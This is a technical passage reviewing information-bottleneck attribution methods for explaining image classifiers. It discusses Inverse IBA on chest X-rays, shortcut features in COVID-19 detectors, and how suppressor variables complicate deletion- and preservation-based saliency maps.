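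Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, ran IBA on different layers of the same vision transformer. In a photograph of a cannon, one layer's map marked the barrel, another's the top of the wheels, and a third's the bottom of the wheels. No layer consistently gave the best insertion and deletion scores. A single IBA map can therefore omit parts of the image that a map from another layer of the same network would mark for the same prediction.

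The CoIBA method uses one mask for several layers. Each image patch gets a single value of $\lambda$, and the method adds noise to that patch at every chosen layer. On 6,000 photographs and a standard transformer, this improved the deletion score from 17.23 to 13.01 and the insertion score from 59.06 to 62.58, on a scale of 0 to 100.

Hong and colleagues extend the zero-bit guarantee to all the chosen layers. However, they usually started the bottleneck at layer 4, and a transformer exchanges information between patches from its first layer. Other patches may therefore already hold some of the content of a patch that CoIBA replaces with noise, so a score of zero bits still does not prove that the patch's original pixels had no influence.

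### Randomness, negative evidence and forced explanations

*Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) introduced M2IB, a version of IBA for models such as CLIP, which score how well a picture matches a caption. In *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) criticise M2IB because its random noise can produce different maps from run to run, and changing $\beta$ can change the explanation completely. They also note that bits are never negative, so the map cannot distinguish evidence for a caption from evidence against it. In one of their examples, M2IB marks a cat's face although the caption is about a dog.

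They propose a method without noise or $\beta$. It multiplies all the features in a layer by the same number, lowers that number from 1 to 0, and credits each feature with its contribution to the change in the match score. The credits add up to the total change and can be negative. By symmetry, two equally strong signs with the same role get equal credit, so it avoids IBA's arbitrary choice between them. But unlike IBA, it doesn't measure information in bits or provide the guarantee about zeros.

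Zhu and colleagues measured how much the match score fell when only the important parts of the image remained. On ImageNet photographs, the drop was 0.90 for their method and 1.16 for M2IB, but on Flickr8k the two were almost equal, at 1.45 and 1.47. The drop still depended on the layer. For captions on ImageNet, it rose from 0.42 at layer 9 to 2.37 at layer 3.

A bottleneck can also produce an explanation when there is nothing to explain. In *TIB*, Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026) studied pictures paired with the wrong captions. The usual objective treats every pair as equally reliable, so it rewards a mask for preserving accidental links between picture and caption as well as meaningful ones, producing what they call "forced explanations". The jump in ResNet-50's accuracy with IBA's masks may be a related effect in ordinary classification, since those masks were also chosen to support a label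 whether or not the network had predicted it.

TIB trains an extra branch of the network to estimate how unreliable each picture-caption pair is, expressed as a variance. The basic version of the loss pushes the mask to fit the caption a quarter as strongly when the variance is 4 as when it is 1. The variance also sets the strength of the noise. In Huang and colleagues' examples, the heat map fades when the picture and caption don't match at all. An unreliable estimate could presumably also fade a map that should be strong.

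### Medical images

Some medical systems train the bottleneck together with the classifier. This produces a new model, whereas IBA explains an existing one. *Information Bottleneck-based Causal Attention for Multi-label Medical Image Recognition* (2025) trains a classifier to find several diseases, using a separate attention map for each one and a penalty on information the label does not require. *SMILE* (2026) is a self-explaining bottleneck model for diagnosis from several kinds of data. The penalty on unneeded information could also discourage such a model from attending to a second sign of disease when one is enough to predict the label.

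Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images*, tested IBA and InputIBA on existing classifiers for leukaemia. Each classifier took images of many white blood cells from one person and produced a single diagnosis. One dataset covered 106 patients, and the other had 81,214 cell images from 242 people, including healthy donors.

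InputIBA did best on everyday photographs but not reliably on blood cells, where no method was best on every test. On the smaller blood-cell dataset, Grad-CAM did best in the pixel deletion and insertion tests, and also when the classifier was retrained after removing the highest-ranked pixels. On the larger dataset, IBA and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network, did best after retraining, while InputIBA and LRP did best on deletion and insertion.

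A medical expert marked the relevant structures on a few cells. All the methods agreed with the expert on some cells, but on others they marked different regions and matched the expert only sometimes. For some cells, IBA picked out abnormal material around the nucleus or structures inside it. In the smaller dataset, it also marked red blood cells around the white cell, which could mean either that the classifier used them as a shortcut or that the map was wrong.

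Sadafi and colleagues also chose the layer by trial and error. They tested every convolutional layer in the main part of the network and got the best signal from the third, although the usual advice is to place the bottleneck deep in the network, where the information estimate is most accurate.

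## Crediting every informative region in a chest X-ray

When either of two opacities is enough for a prediction of pneumonia, IBA can assign zero bits to one of them. In 2021, Khakzar and colleagues proposed Inverse IBA as a remedy. It uses the same kind of noise mask but looks for the features whose loss destroys the prediction. They say on their project page that it finds "any region that has predictive information for the model". That is a stronger claim than saying it finds necessary regions, and it is true for only some kinds of evidence.

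### The argument for deletion

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. IBA keeps only as much of the image as the prediction needs.
2. Once those regions are gone, other regions may still predict the disease.
3. Someone reading a chest X-ray wants to see every predictive cue.
4. The preservation game should therefore become a deletion game, which removes the smallest set of features that leaves no predictive information behind.

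A separate group found support for the first premise. Demir, Irmakci and colleagues (2021), in *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis*, applied ordinary IBA to a network that detects COVID-19 in CT scans. Four physicians compared its maps with Grad-CAM's on 30 scans and mostly preferred IBA's. But Demir and colleagues warn that IBA "tends to underestimate the region of interest", which they attribute to its penalty on information. This matters because they wanted to judge the severity of the disease from how much of the lung it had affected.

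However, IBA does not always drop the duplicates. In the 2022 test with two interchangeable patches, a negative correlation between their credit means that one patch tended to get less when the other got more. Khakzar (2023), in *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation*, reports a correlation of −0.680 for extremal perturbations but only −0.223 for IBA. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* also shows M2IB, another preservation method, marking several copies of one object in a photograph.

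The second premise is saturation, a familiar problem that *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) describes as widespread in modern classifiers.

Khakzar's 2021 paper states the third premise, that any predictive marker helps clinicians, without testing it on readers. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2026), in *Med-CAM*, instead recommend showing the smallest evidence that sustains the diagnosis, so that a clinician can check whether the model used a medically relevant structure. Their method trains a small network on each image to draw a mask, which must preserve both the classifier's output and its internal activations. On skin photographs, the masks raised the classifier's average confidence from 75% to 93%. Suhail and colleagues did not test their maps on readers either, so the disagreement remains about what the maps are for. A doctor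 estimating how far a disease has spread needs to see more than the smallest sufficient region.

### Reversing the loss

IBA minimises $\beta\,\mathcal{L}_I - \log p_c(Z)$, where $\mathcal{L}_I$ is the information term and $Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\varepsilon$ is the mixture of features and noise. Khakzar and colleagues make two changes. They swap the roles of feature and noise in the version that the network receives,

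$$Z_{\text{inv}} = (1-\lambda)R + \lambda\varepsilon,$$

and they reverse the sign of the prediction term, so that the search lowers the probability instead of raising it:

$$\beta\,\mathcal{L}_I + \log p_c(Z_{\text{inv}}).$$

In $Z_{\text{inv}}$, unlike everywhere else here, a mask value of 1 means "removed" and 0 means "kept". The information term is unchanged, so it still measures what would pass through $Z$, which is now the content of the removed features.

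Both changes are necessary. The table shows which way each term pushes the mask value of a feature that supports the prediction.

| Input to the network | Goal for the probability | Push from the prediction term | Push from the information term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Z$ | High | Towards 1 | Towards 0 | IBA |
| $Z_{\text{inv}}$ | High | Towards 0 | Towards 0 | Blank map |
| $Z$ | Low | Towards 0 | Towards 0 | Blank map |
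| $Z_{\text{inv}}$ | Low | Towards 1 | Towards 0 | Inverse IBA |

With only one change, the two terms push in the same direction and the map is zero everywhere. With both changes, the terms oppose each other again, and a feature gets a high value only if removing it lowers the probability enough to outweigh the penalty.

Zero bits also mean something different in Inverse IBA. In IBA, the network still makes its prediction without the zero-bit regions, so they are not necessary. In Inverse IBA, the network receives those regions intact, so if it no longer makes the prediction after the search, the regions together are not sufficient for it. They may still contain evidence that works only in combination with something the mask removed.

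### The two-lung X-ray again

With the same probabilities and costs as in the IBA example, the Inverse IBA totals are:

| What the mask removes | Prediction term | Information term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither opacity | −0.11 | 0 | −0.11 |
| One opacity | −0.11 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Both opacities | −2.30 | 1.0 | −1.30 |

The best mask removes both, so both lungs appear on the map. IBA would keep only one of them.

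Removing only one of the two opacities is worse than removing neither, so a search that starts from the intact image could stop without removing anything. If Inverse IBA starts from the same mask values as IBA, all close to 1, it begins with nearly everything removed. It would then only have to restore what doesn't matter, as Fong and Vedaldi's search does when it starts from a large disc.

The result also depends on the penalty for marking each opacity. Removing both opacities lowers the prediction term by 2.20, so Inverse IBA marks them only if the penalty is below 1.10 for each. IBA gains the same 2.20 by keeping just one opacity, so it marks one at any penalty below 2.20. If the penalty is 1.5 per opacity, IBA marks one lung and Inverse IBA marks nothing. With three interchangeable signs, the limit for Inverse IBA falls to 0.73 per sign. The deletion map is therefore most likely to be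 blank where the redundancy is greatest, unless the penalty is weak.

### The X-rays and the networks

Khakzar and colleagues used two collections of chest X-rays. The labels in NIH ChestX-ray8 cover eight findings, and experts have drawn boxes around the findings in some images. BrixIA contains X-rays of COVID-19 patients with a severity score for each of six lung zones, three per lung.

*Vision Transformer-based Model for Severity Quantification of Lung Pneumonia Using Chest X-ray* (2023) reports that the BrixIA collection has 4,695 images and explains the scores. A zone with no abnormality scores 0. A score of 1 means infiltrates (abnormal material) in the supporting tissue around the air sacs. Scores of 2 and 3 mean infiltrates in both the supporting tissue and the air sacs, mostly in the supporting tissue at 2 and mostly in the air sacs at 3. The six zone scores add up to a total between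 0 and 18.

All three networks were DenseNet-121, a convolutional network in which each layer passes its output to every later layer in the same block. The first classified the eight NIH findings. The second predicted the total BrixIA score. The third had three detectors, one each for the presence of a zone scored 3, a zone scored 2, and a zone scored 0 or 1. Khakzar and colleagues placed the bottleneck after the third of the network's four blocks, where a 224 × 224 pixel image has been reduced to a 14 × 14 grid.

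The score-3 detector suits the argument because a single zone scored 3 is enough to make "yes" the correct answer. An X-ray with several such zones therefore contains redundant evidence, according to the labels.

### An enlarged heart and a set of lung zones

The paper illustrates Inverse IBA with one X-ray from each collection. On the NIH image, which shows an enlarged heart, the method marked both sides of the heart as informative. On the BrixIA image, IBA marked two zones scored 3, while Inverse IBA marked every zone scored 3 and a zone scored 1.

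The extra zone is hard to justify from the labels, because mild disease in one zone is not evidence of severe disease in another, although a network might have learned that the two tend to occur together. The loss could also explain the extra zone, because it uses a logarithm, which keeps falling as an already low probability is reduced further. Suppose that an X-ray has a score of 4 before the sigmoid, to which two opacities contribute 3 each and a faint shadow contributes 0.5. Removing the shadow lowers $\log p_c$ by only 0.012 while both opacities are present, but by 0.45, nearly 40 times as much, once they have been removed.

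Inverse IBA can therefore mark more than the smallest region whose removal changes the prediction. This supports the claim that it finds weak cues as well as strong ones, but it also means that a marked region may have had almost no effect on the original prediction.

For the heart X-ray, Khakzar and colleagues removed equal areas of the regions marked by each method, and removing the Inverse IBA region changed the output more. Using equal areas made the comparison fairer, since a larger region would have had an advantage. Deletion scores over the whole dataset also favoured Inverse IBA. But Inverse IBA still had an advantage because it had optimised its masks to lower the output.

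### Overlap with expert annotations

The second test compared thresholded maps with the experts' boxes on the NIH images and with the scored lung zones on the BrixIA images. Khakzar and colleagues obtained the zones by outlining each lung with a segmentation network and dividing it into three. The table gives the mean IoU, where 1 is a perfect match. Integrated gradients averages gradients along the path from a blank image to the real one, and Multi-layer IBA combines IBA maps from several layers.

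| Method | NIH, all findings | BrixIA, score 0 or 1 | BrixIA, score 2 | BrixIA, score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.077 | 0.110 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.076 | 0.176 | 0.130 | 0.140 |
| LRP | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradients | 0.114 | 0.040 | 0.019 | 0.052 |
| IBA | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.130 | 0.222 |
| Inverse IBA | 0.088 | 0.194 | 0.245 | 0.243 |
| Multi-layer IBA | 0.189 | 0.171 | 0.257 | 0.257 |

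On the NIH images, Inverse IBA did worse than both IBA and a plain gradient map. If Inverse IBA had added missing signs of the disease to IBA's map, the overlap with the boxes should have risen. Adding area to a map with an IoU of 0.114 raises the IoU as long as more than 0.114/1.114, or about 10%, of the new area lies inside the box. So if Inverse IBA mostly extended IBA's regions, about 90% or more of the extra area fell outside the boxes. This is only a rough estimate, because the two maps can also differ in other ways and the published figures are averages.

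A region can matter to the network and still match a box badly, because the network may not use the features that people annotate and because a box also contains pixels that are not evidence. Suppose a network recognises an enlarged heart by its left and right edges, which fill 20 of the 100 grid cells in the box. A map that marks exactly the edges has an IoU of 0.2, while a blob over 60 cells in the middle of the heart has an IoU of 0.6, but deleting the edges would lower the output more than deleting the blob. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* makes a similar point about M2IB, whose mean IoU was only 22.59% although it did better than the other methods tested. Its maps follow the shape of an object, so comparing them with boxes understates their quality.

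The other possibility is that the map is wrong. Deleting features can also lower the output by disrupting the network, and the overlap would then be poor for a less flattering reason. To separate these cases, one can first check that the boxed region matters to the model. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, did this for six models that answer written questions about images. They kept an X-ray only if it passed three tests:

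1. The model answered correctly whether the finding was present.
2. Its answer changed when a generator removed the finding from all of its boxes at once.
3. Its answer stayed the same when the generator edited the rest of the image.

That left 3,940 samples. Editing all the boxes together matters when signs are redundant, because removing the opacity from only one lung would not have changed the answer. Even on these samples, none of 11 established attribution methods was reliable. When the models answered directly, the best mean IoU among the 11 was 39.2% on one dataset and 13.6% on another, and the method that reached 39.2% had marked almost the whole image. Low overlap can therefore result from the attribution method rather than the model. Xiong and colleagues did not test IBA or Inverse IBA, and the 2021 study did not check its NIH boxes in this way.

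### Why the lung zones gave a better result

On BrixIA, Inverse IBA beat IBA for all three detectors. The reference regions in this dataset favour a method that finds every sign. Suppose that all zones are the same size and three of them score 3. A map that covers exactly two of those three has an IoU of 2/3, while a map that covers all three but wrongly includes one lower-scoring zone has an IoU of 3/4.

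The gains do not follow the theory very closely, however. Redundancy should matter most for the score-3 detector, which supplied the published example, but its IoU rose by only 0.021, compared with 0.115 for the score-2 detector. Multi-layer IBA, which preserves the prediction, did slightly better than Inverse IBA on both detectors. The paper gives no error bars for these figures.

### Does deletion find every informative region?

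Khakzar and colleagues' conclusion depends on the unstated premise that nothing predictive is left unmarked once the prediction is gone. The toy models show where this premise fails. The table gives the best masks when each region carries a penalty of 0.5 and the probability is 0.9 or 0.1.

| Model | IBA keeps | Inverse IBA removes | Informative regions missing from the Inverse IBA map |
|---|---|---|---|
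| 1: A or B | A; or B | A with B | None |
| 2: A and B | A with B | A; or B | B; or A |
| 3: A, with B or C | A with B; or A with C | A | B and C |

In Model 3, removing A gives a total of 0.5 − 2.30 = −1.80. Removing B and C has the same effect on the probability but doubles the penalty, for a total of −1.30. Removing all three increases the penalty further without lowering the probability any more. The map therefore marks only A, although B and C are also informative.

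Inverse IBA finds every cue when the cues can replace each other, as in Model 1. It can omit a cue that works only together with another, because removing the other cue already makes it useless. IBA has the opposite weakness and can omit a cue that another can replace. Combining the two maps does not fully solve the problem, since for Model 3 IBA adds B or C but not both.

Inverse IBA works better on a network whose score is a sum of separate contributions than on Models 2 and 3. Removing any one contribution lowers the score even after the others are gone, so the method can find every contribution whose effect on the score outweighs the penalty for removing it. The claim to find "all" informative regions is therefore reasonable when the evidence is additive or interchangeable, but wrong in general.

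### Which signs on an X-ray are interchangeable

Evidence is likely to be interchangeable when a disease leaves the same mark in several places, as with pneumonia in both lungs, several nodules, or several zones with the same severity score. One nodule is enough to answer "Is there a nodule?", so a second adds little once the network is confident.

A diagnosis that depends on a comparison is more likely to need evidence from several regions together. Radiologists commonly call a heart enlarged if it is wider than half the inside of the chest. This measurement requires both edges of the heart and both walls of the chest. Hiding one of these boundaries could spoil the measurement, so a deletion method might mark that boundary alone, while a preservation method would have to keep all four. The same problem can arise with a collapsed lung when the sign is a shift of the heart or windpipe relative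 to other structures.

The network may not use the signs the way a radiologist does. If one side of the heart was enough for IBA and Inverse IBA had to remove both, the network was treating each side as separate evidence and not measuring the heart's width. This conclusion would need a direct test, because each position in the 14 × 14 grid draws on a wide area of the X-ray, so a feature on one side of the heart may already contain information about the other.

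Xiong and colleagues handle combinations by choosing them in advance. Their method, MedFocus, outlines 11 anatomical regions and blacks out the box around each one in turn. It does the same for clinically sensible groups, such as the two lungs together, and reports the region or group whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's original answer. For the two-lung X-ray, the method should report both lungs. It would miss a redundant pair that nobody had grouped in advance, and it reports only one region or group, which may not include every informative region.

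### Sharper maps from several layers

Like InputIBA, Multi-layer IBA is meant to sharpen the coarse map from a deep layer without the errors of a map from an early layer. In the patch tests reprinted by Khakzar, IBA's score for crediting an irrelevant patch, where lower is better, rose from 0.211 at the deepest layer to 0.315 at the earliest.

Multi-layer IBA runs IBA after each of the first three blocks, thresholds the three maps and keeps only the area that they share:

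$$\mathcal{T}(\text{IBA}_1) \cap \mathcal{T}(\text{IBA}_2) \cap \mathcal{T}(\text{IBA}_3),$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ turns a map into marked and unmarked pixels. The early layers supply the detail, and the deep layer excludes most of the irrelevant areas. On the NIH images this gave the highest overlap of the seven methods, 0.189. On one X-ray with an enlarged heart, IBA had marked the entire region, while the combined map marked only its corners.

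This improvement works against the aim of showing every cue, because an intersection can only remove area from the maps it combines. Those maps come from IBA, which may already have dropped a redundant sign. If IBA keeps the left opacity at one layer and the right opacity at another, the combined map is blank. Khakzar calls the method a "trick" that seems to work in practice, and considers InputIBA better grounded in theory.

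### Explaining a severity score

The network that predicts total severity needs another loss, because its output is a number and not a class. If $\Phi(Z)$ is the predicted total from the noisy features, Khakzar and colleagues consider three ways to replace the prediction term:

- **Squared error** uses $(\Phi(Z)-y)^2$, where $y$ is the total assigned by radiologists. When $y$ is small, the search looks for regions that keep the prediction low, so it marks healthy zones.
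- **Maximisation** favours regions that raise the prediction. The paper prints the loss as $\Phi(Z)^2$, which needs a minus sign if the search is to minimise it.
- **Deviation** uses $(\Phi(Z)-\Phi(X))^2$, where $\Phi(X)$ is the network's own prediction for the original X-ray. It is the closest match to ordinary IBA.

When a network predicts a total score, a preservation method can find every sign without inversion. Suppose three zones score 3 each and the network correctly sums them to 9. If the mask hides one zone, the prediction falls to 6 and the deviation loss rises by 9, so the mask has to keep all three zones unless the information penalty is very high. IBA drops redundant signs because a yes-or-no output levels off as signs accumulate, whereas a total keeps rising. For a disease that the labels grade by extent, explaining the total may be simpler than reversing the search.

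Khakzar and colleagues conclude that this network had learned the severity of each zone, although its training labels contained only total scores. They gave every pixel the severity score of its zone and correlated these scores with the heat maps. The correlation was between 0.44 and 0.48, depending on the loss, compared with 0.0004 for random maps.

Random maps are too weak a baseline if the pixels outside the lungs count as zero. Suppose the lungs fill 40% of an X-ray and the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 each cover a quarter of the lung area. A map that marks both lungs, with no information about severity, would then have a correlation of 0.72. The reported figures could therefore come partly from a network that responds to the lungs without distinguishing between zones. Computing the correlation only over pixels inside the lungs would show whether they do.

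### Similar accuracy from different features

In their last experiment, Khakzar and colleagues used Inverse IBA to compare two networks trained on the NIH images. Any given finding is absent from most X-rays, so negative examples contribute most of an ordinary loss. One network was trained with this loss, and the other with a loss that gave more weight to positive examples.

The two networks were almost equally good at telling X-rays with a finding from those without it. Their AUC, the probability that a random positive image gets a higher score than a random negative one, was 0.790 for the ordinary loss and 0.788 for the weighted loss. Average precision, another measure of ranking, was 0.243 and 0.236, respectively. The mean IoU with the experts' boxes was higher for the weighted loss, at 0.065 compared with 0.024 for the ordinary loss. It rose from 0.071 to 0.131 for an enlarged heart and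 from 0.0 to 0.066 for pneumonia. It fell only for masses, from 0.102 to 0.097.

Khakzar and colleagues take this to mean that the weighted network had learned features closer to the disease. If so, a hospital choosing by AUC alone would have slightly preferred the network that relied less on the annotated findings. But the weighting also tends to raise the probabilities for positive findings, and Inverse IBA's loss depends on those probabilities. Raising them could alter the balance between the loss's two terms and so change the size of the marked regions, even if the features were the same. AUC would not reflect such a shift, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

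The measurement may also be unstable. Inverse IBA's mean IoU on the NIH images is 0.088 in the comparison of methods but 0.065 in the comparison of networks, even for the better network, and the paper does not explain the difference. That difference of 0.023 is more than half of the 0.041 gap between the two networks and almost as large as the 0.026 by which Inverse IBA fell short of IBA, so neither comparison is precise.

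### Later use

Independent tests of Inverse IBA are hard to find. Later work, such as InputIBA and the versions of IBA for image-text models and video, has mostly extended the preservation form.

The 2022 experiment with two interchangeable patches would have been a direct test of whether inverse IBA credits every informative region. Khakzar and colleagues applied it to nine methods, including ordinary IBA, but not to inverse IBA.

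## Regions that inform about the disease and regions the model uses

A region of an X-ray can be informative about the patient's disease, the model's output, or both. Inverse IBA highlights regions that are informative about the output, but a doctor who sees a highlighted region will probably assume that it shows the disease. This can mislead the doctor, because a model can fail to use a real sign of disease or can depend on a mark unrelated to the patient's body.

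### Information about the label and about the output

Suppose half of the patients in a hospital's X-ray collection have pneumonia. An opacity appears in the lungs of 90% of the patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. The hospital also has a portable X-ray machine that prints a letter in the corner of the image. Staff mostly use it for patients too sick to walk, so the letter also appears in the images of 90% of the patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. A network trained on these images learns to predict pneumonia whenever the letter is present, without using the lungs, and is right 90% of the time.

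A second hospital then buys the network. Its staff use the same kind of machine for half of all patients, ill or not. The table gives the number of bits each feature carries at each hospital, assuming the opacity and the letter are related only through the disease.

| Feature | About the disease, first hospital | About the output, first hospital | About the disease, second hospital | About the output, second hospital |
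|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Letter | 0.531 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At the first hospital, the opacity and the letter are equally informative about the disease, so we cannot tell which one the network uses by measuring how informative each is about the label. The opacity also carries 0.320 bits of information about the network's output, because it tends to appear on the same images as the letter. At the second hospital, the network ignores the opacity, which is a real sign of the disease, and bases every answer on the letter, which is uninformative there, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as chance.

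A deletion or preservation method with a harmless fill would mark the letter, not the opacity, at both hospitals. This would correctly explain what the model uses, but it would be of little use for identifying pneumonia.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detection

A shortcut is a feature, such as the printed letter, that accompanies the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) looked for shortcuts in networks built like those in recent publications. Their first dataset combined 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19, all from one American hospital, with 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, taken from journal figures and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore separated the two labels. Their second dataset, which was meant to be cleaner, had 96,270 negative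 and 1,596 positive images, all from the same region of Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 networks on each dataset and tested them on new images from the same sources and on images from the other dataset. They report AUCs above 0.99 on the same sources. On the other dataset, the AUC fell to 0.76 for networks trained on one collection and 0.70 for those trained on the other. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost about half or more of their advantage over chance. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19, so infected patients with clear lungs do not fully explain it.

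To find out what the networks used, they drew maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also often marked the image borders, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart and the printed letters that distinguish left from right (iGOS++ found printed characters too). On one X-ray of a COVID-19 patient, only the diaphragm was marked. The network may have ignored real signs in the lungs, but we can't tell from the map alone, because a gradient method can miss redundant evidence.

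DeGrave and colleagues then tested the letters by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

- On the positive image, the log-odds of COVID-19 fell from 10.00 to 4.37. None of the random patches caused a larger fall.
- On the negative image, the log-odds rose from −13.86 to −0.01. The reported p-value of 0.005 implies that about four of the random patches caused a larger rise.

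This is good evidence that the network responded to the letters, at least in this pair of images. In the positive image, the predicted probability of COVID-19 fell only from 0.99995 to 0.987. The answer remained "COVID-19", so the letter was not necessary under the definition based on a change of prediction. In the negative image, the probability rose from about one in a million to 0.498, just short of changing the answer. A developer who checks only whether the answer changes could miss a strong shortcut.

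The networks may also have used the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues trained generators to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and back. The generators changed the lungs as well as the letters and borders, and the classifiers' predictions reliably changed. The study does not separate the contribution of each change.

Testing at another hospital does not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam with an AUC of at least 0.94 even on the other dataset. For example, if COVID-19 is more common among men in both datasets, a network can use sex as a shortcut in both.

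One can also look for shortcuts in the data without explaining any diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that respond to one property, such as sharpness or contrast, and checks whether they can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones. The networks could separate them in COVIDx, an early open collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This test measures information about the label, so a positive result shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a particular diagnostic model uses it.

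### Suppressors

The printed letter was at least informative about the disease at the first hospital. A model can also use a suppressor, a feature that is uninformative about the label by itself but helps cancel noise in another feature. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from brain recordings. One channel picks up the brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal.

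The same thing could happen on an X-ray. Let $y$ be 1 if the patient has the disease and −1 if not, and let $n$ be an error in the exposure that brightens or darkens the whole image. The lung area has brightness $x_1 = y + n$, and an empty strip beside the patient has brightness $x_2 = n$. A linear model computes

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 = w_1y + (w_1+w_2)\,n.$$

The error disappears only if $w_2 = -w_1$, so the best model computes $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $y$ exactly.

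Suppose that $n$ is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability, whether or not the patient is ill. A lung brightness $x_1$ of 3 or −3 determines whether the patient is ill, but a brightness of 1 or −1, which occurs in two images out of three, leaves both possibilities equally likely. So $x_1$ alone carries 1/3 of a bit about the disease. The strip alone carries 0 bits, and the two together carry 1 bit. The strip therefore adds 2/3 of a bit for someone who already knows $x_1$.

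The strip alone also carries 0 bits about the model's output, because the output equals $y$. Like a region in Model 4, which requires an odd number of regions, the strip determines the output only in combination with other regions.

A suppressor can have the largest weight in the model. In another example from the 2013 paper, the informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, while the other channel has a correlation of only 0.04, due to chance in the sample. The best linear model gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, and the model's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

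*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, a model can predict the disease better by adjusting for age, which then acts as a suppressor.

### What deletion and preservation credit

Suppose the model $x_1 - x_2$ predicts disease when its score is above 0, and removed values are replaced with their average, 0. The table covers the three possible exposures for a patient with the disease.

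| Exposure error | $x_1$ (lung) | $x_2$ (strip) | Score with both | Score with only $x_1$ kept | Score with only $x_2$ kept | Smallest sufficient and necessary region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | Strip |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Lung |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | Lung |

With only two features, removing one is the same as keeping the other, so deletion and preservation find the same region in each case. When the image is too dark, that region is the empty strip. Removing the lung raises the score from 1 to 2, so occlusion gives the lung a credit of −1 and the strip a credit of 2. For one ill patient in three, both methods would mark a part of the image that shows no part of the patient and contains no information about the disease.

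Deletion and preservation methods give different results for the strip under conditional sampling, which fills the removed part of an image with values that fit the rest. If only the strip remains, the disease is equally likely to be present or absent, so the average score is 0 whatever the strip's brightness. A preservation method will therefore never identify the strip as sufficient. But if the strip is removed from the dark image, the lung brightness of −1 fits a healthy and an ill patient equally well, so the average score falls from 1 to 0 and a deletion method still marks the strip as important.

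*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) covers a more general case, in which both features contain normally distributed noise with a correlation $c$. Again, the average output given $x_2$ alone is flat, but filling in $x_1$ without regard to the correlation makes it vary with $x_2$. Deleting $x_2$ from the model increases the squared error whenever $c$ is not zero. For a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the paper's formulas give an increase of 0.25 for deleting the suppressor and 1.02 for the informative feature. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values based on conditional sampling also credit the suppressor.

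Pattern, a method from the 2013 paper, credits each feature with its covariance with the model's output. In the X-ray example, this covariance is 1 for the lung and 0 for the strip. Pattern can ignore the strip because it uses the whole population of images, whereas a deletion search uses only one image and the model.

### Whether a suppressor is important

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that an attribution method should credit a feature only if it is statistically associated with the target, here the disease. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already called such a dependency "a prerequisite" for importance. Their reason is that someone who learns that a region was important will usually infer that it has something to do with the disease, which is false if the region is a suppressor. Wilming and colleagues worry that a pathologist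 might look for familiar patterns in an attribution map, ignore the rest, and have false beliefs confirmed.

The opposing view is that an explanation should show what the model responds to, and the model $x_1 - x_2$ responds to the strip. Chen and colleagues call such explanations "true to the model", but they think the right kind of explanation depends on the application.

Researchers also disagree about whether to credit a feature that the model does not respond to but that is correlated with one it does. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to credit such a feature, while Adler and colleagues see a benefit in detecting indirect influence. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing and colleagues favor crediting only the features the model responds to for almost all uses.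 Aas and colleagues prefer conditional sampling for risk management because it preserves the correlations between features, and breaking them tests the model on inputs that never occur.

People disagree about suppressors partly because "changing $x_2$" can mean two things. If a technician changes the exposure from −2 to 2, the strip brightens from −2 to 2 and the lung from −1 to 3, so the score stays at 1. Exposure errors don't affect the score because the model uses the strip to cancel them. If someone edits only the strip's pixels from −2 to 2, the score falls from 1 to −3. Deletion and preservation methods edit pixels, so they detect that the score depends on the strip, but not that this dependence protects the score from exposure errors. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues make a similar point about a model of this kind, and say that it puts in doubt what "using a feature" means.

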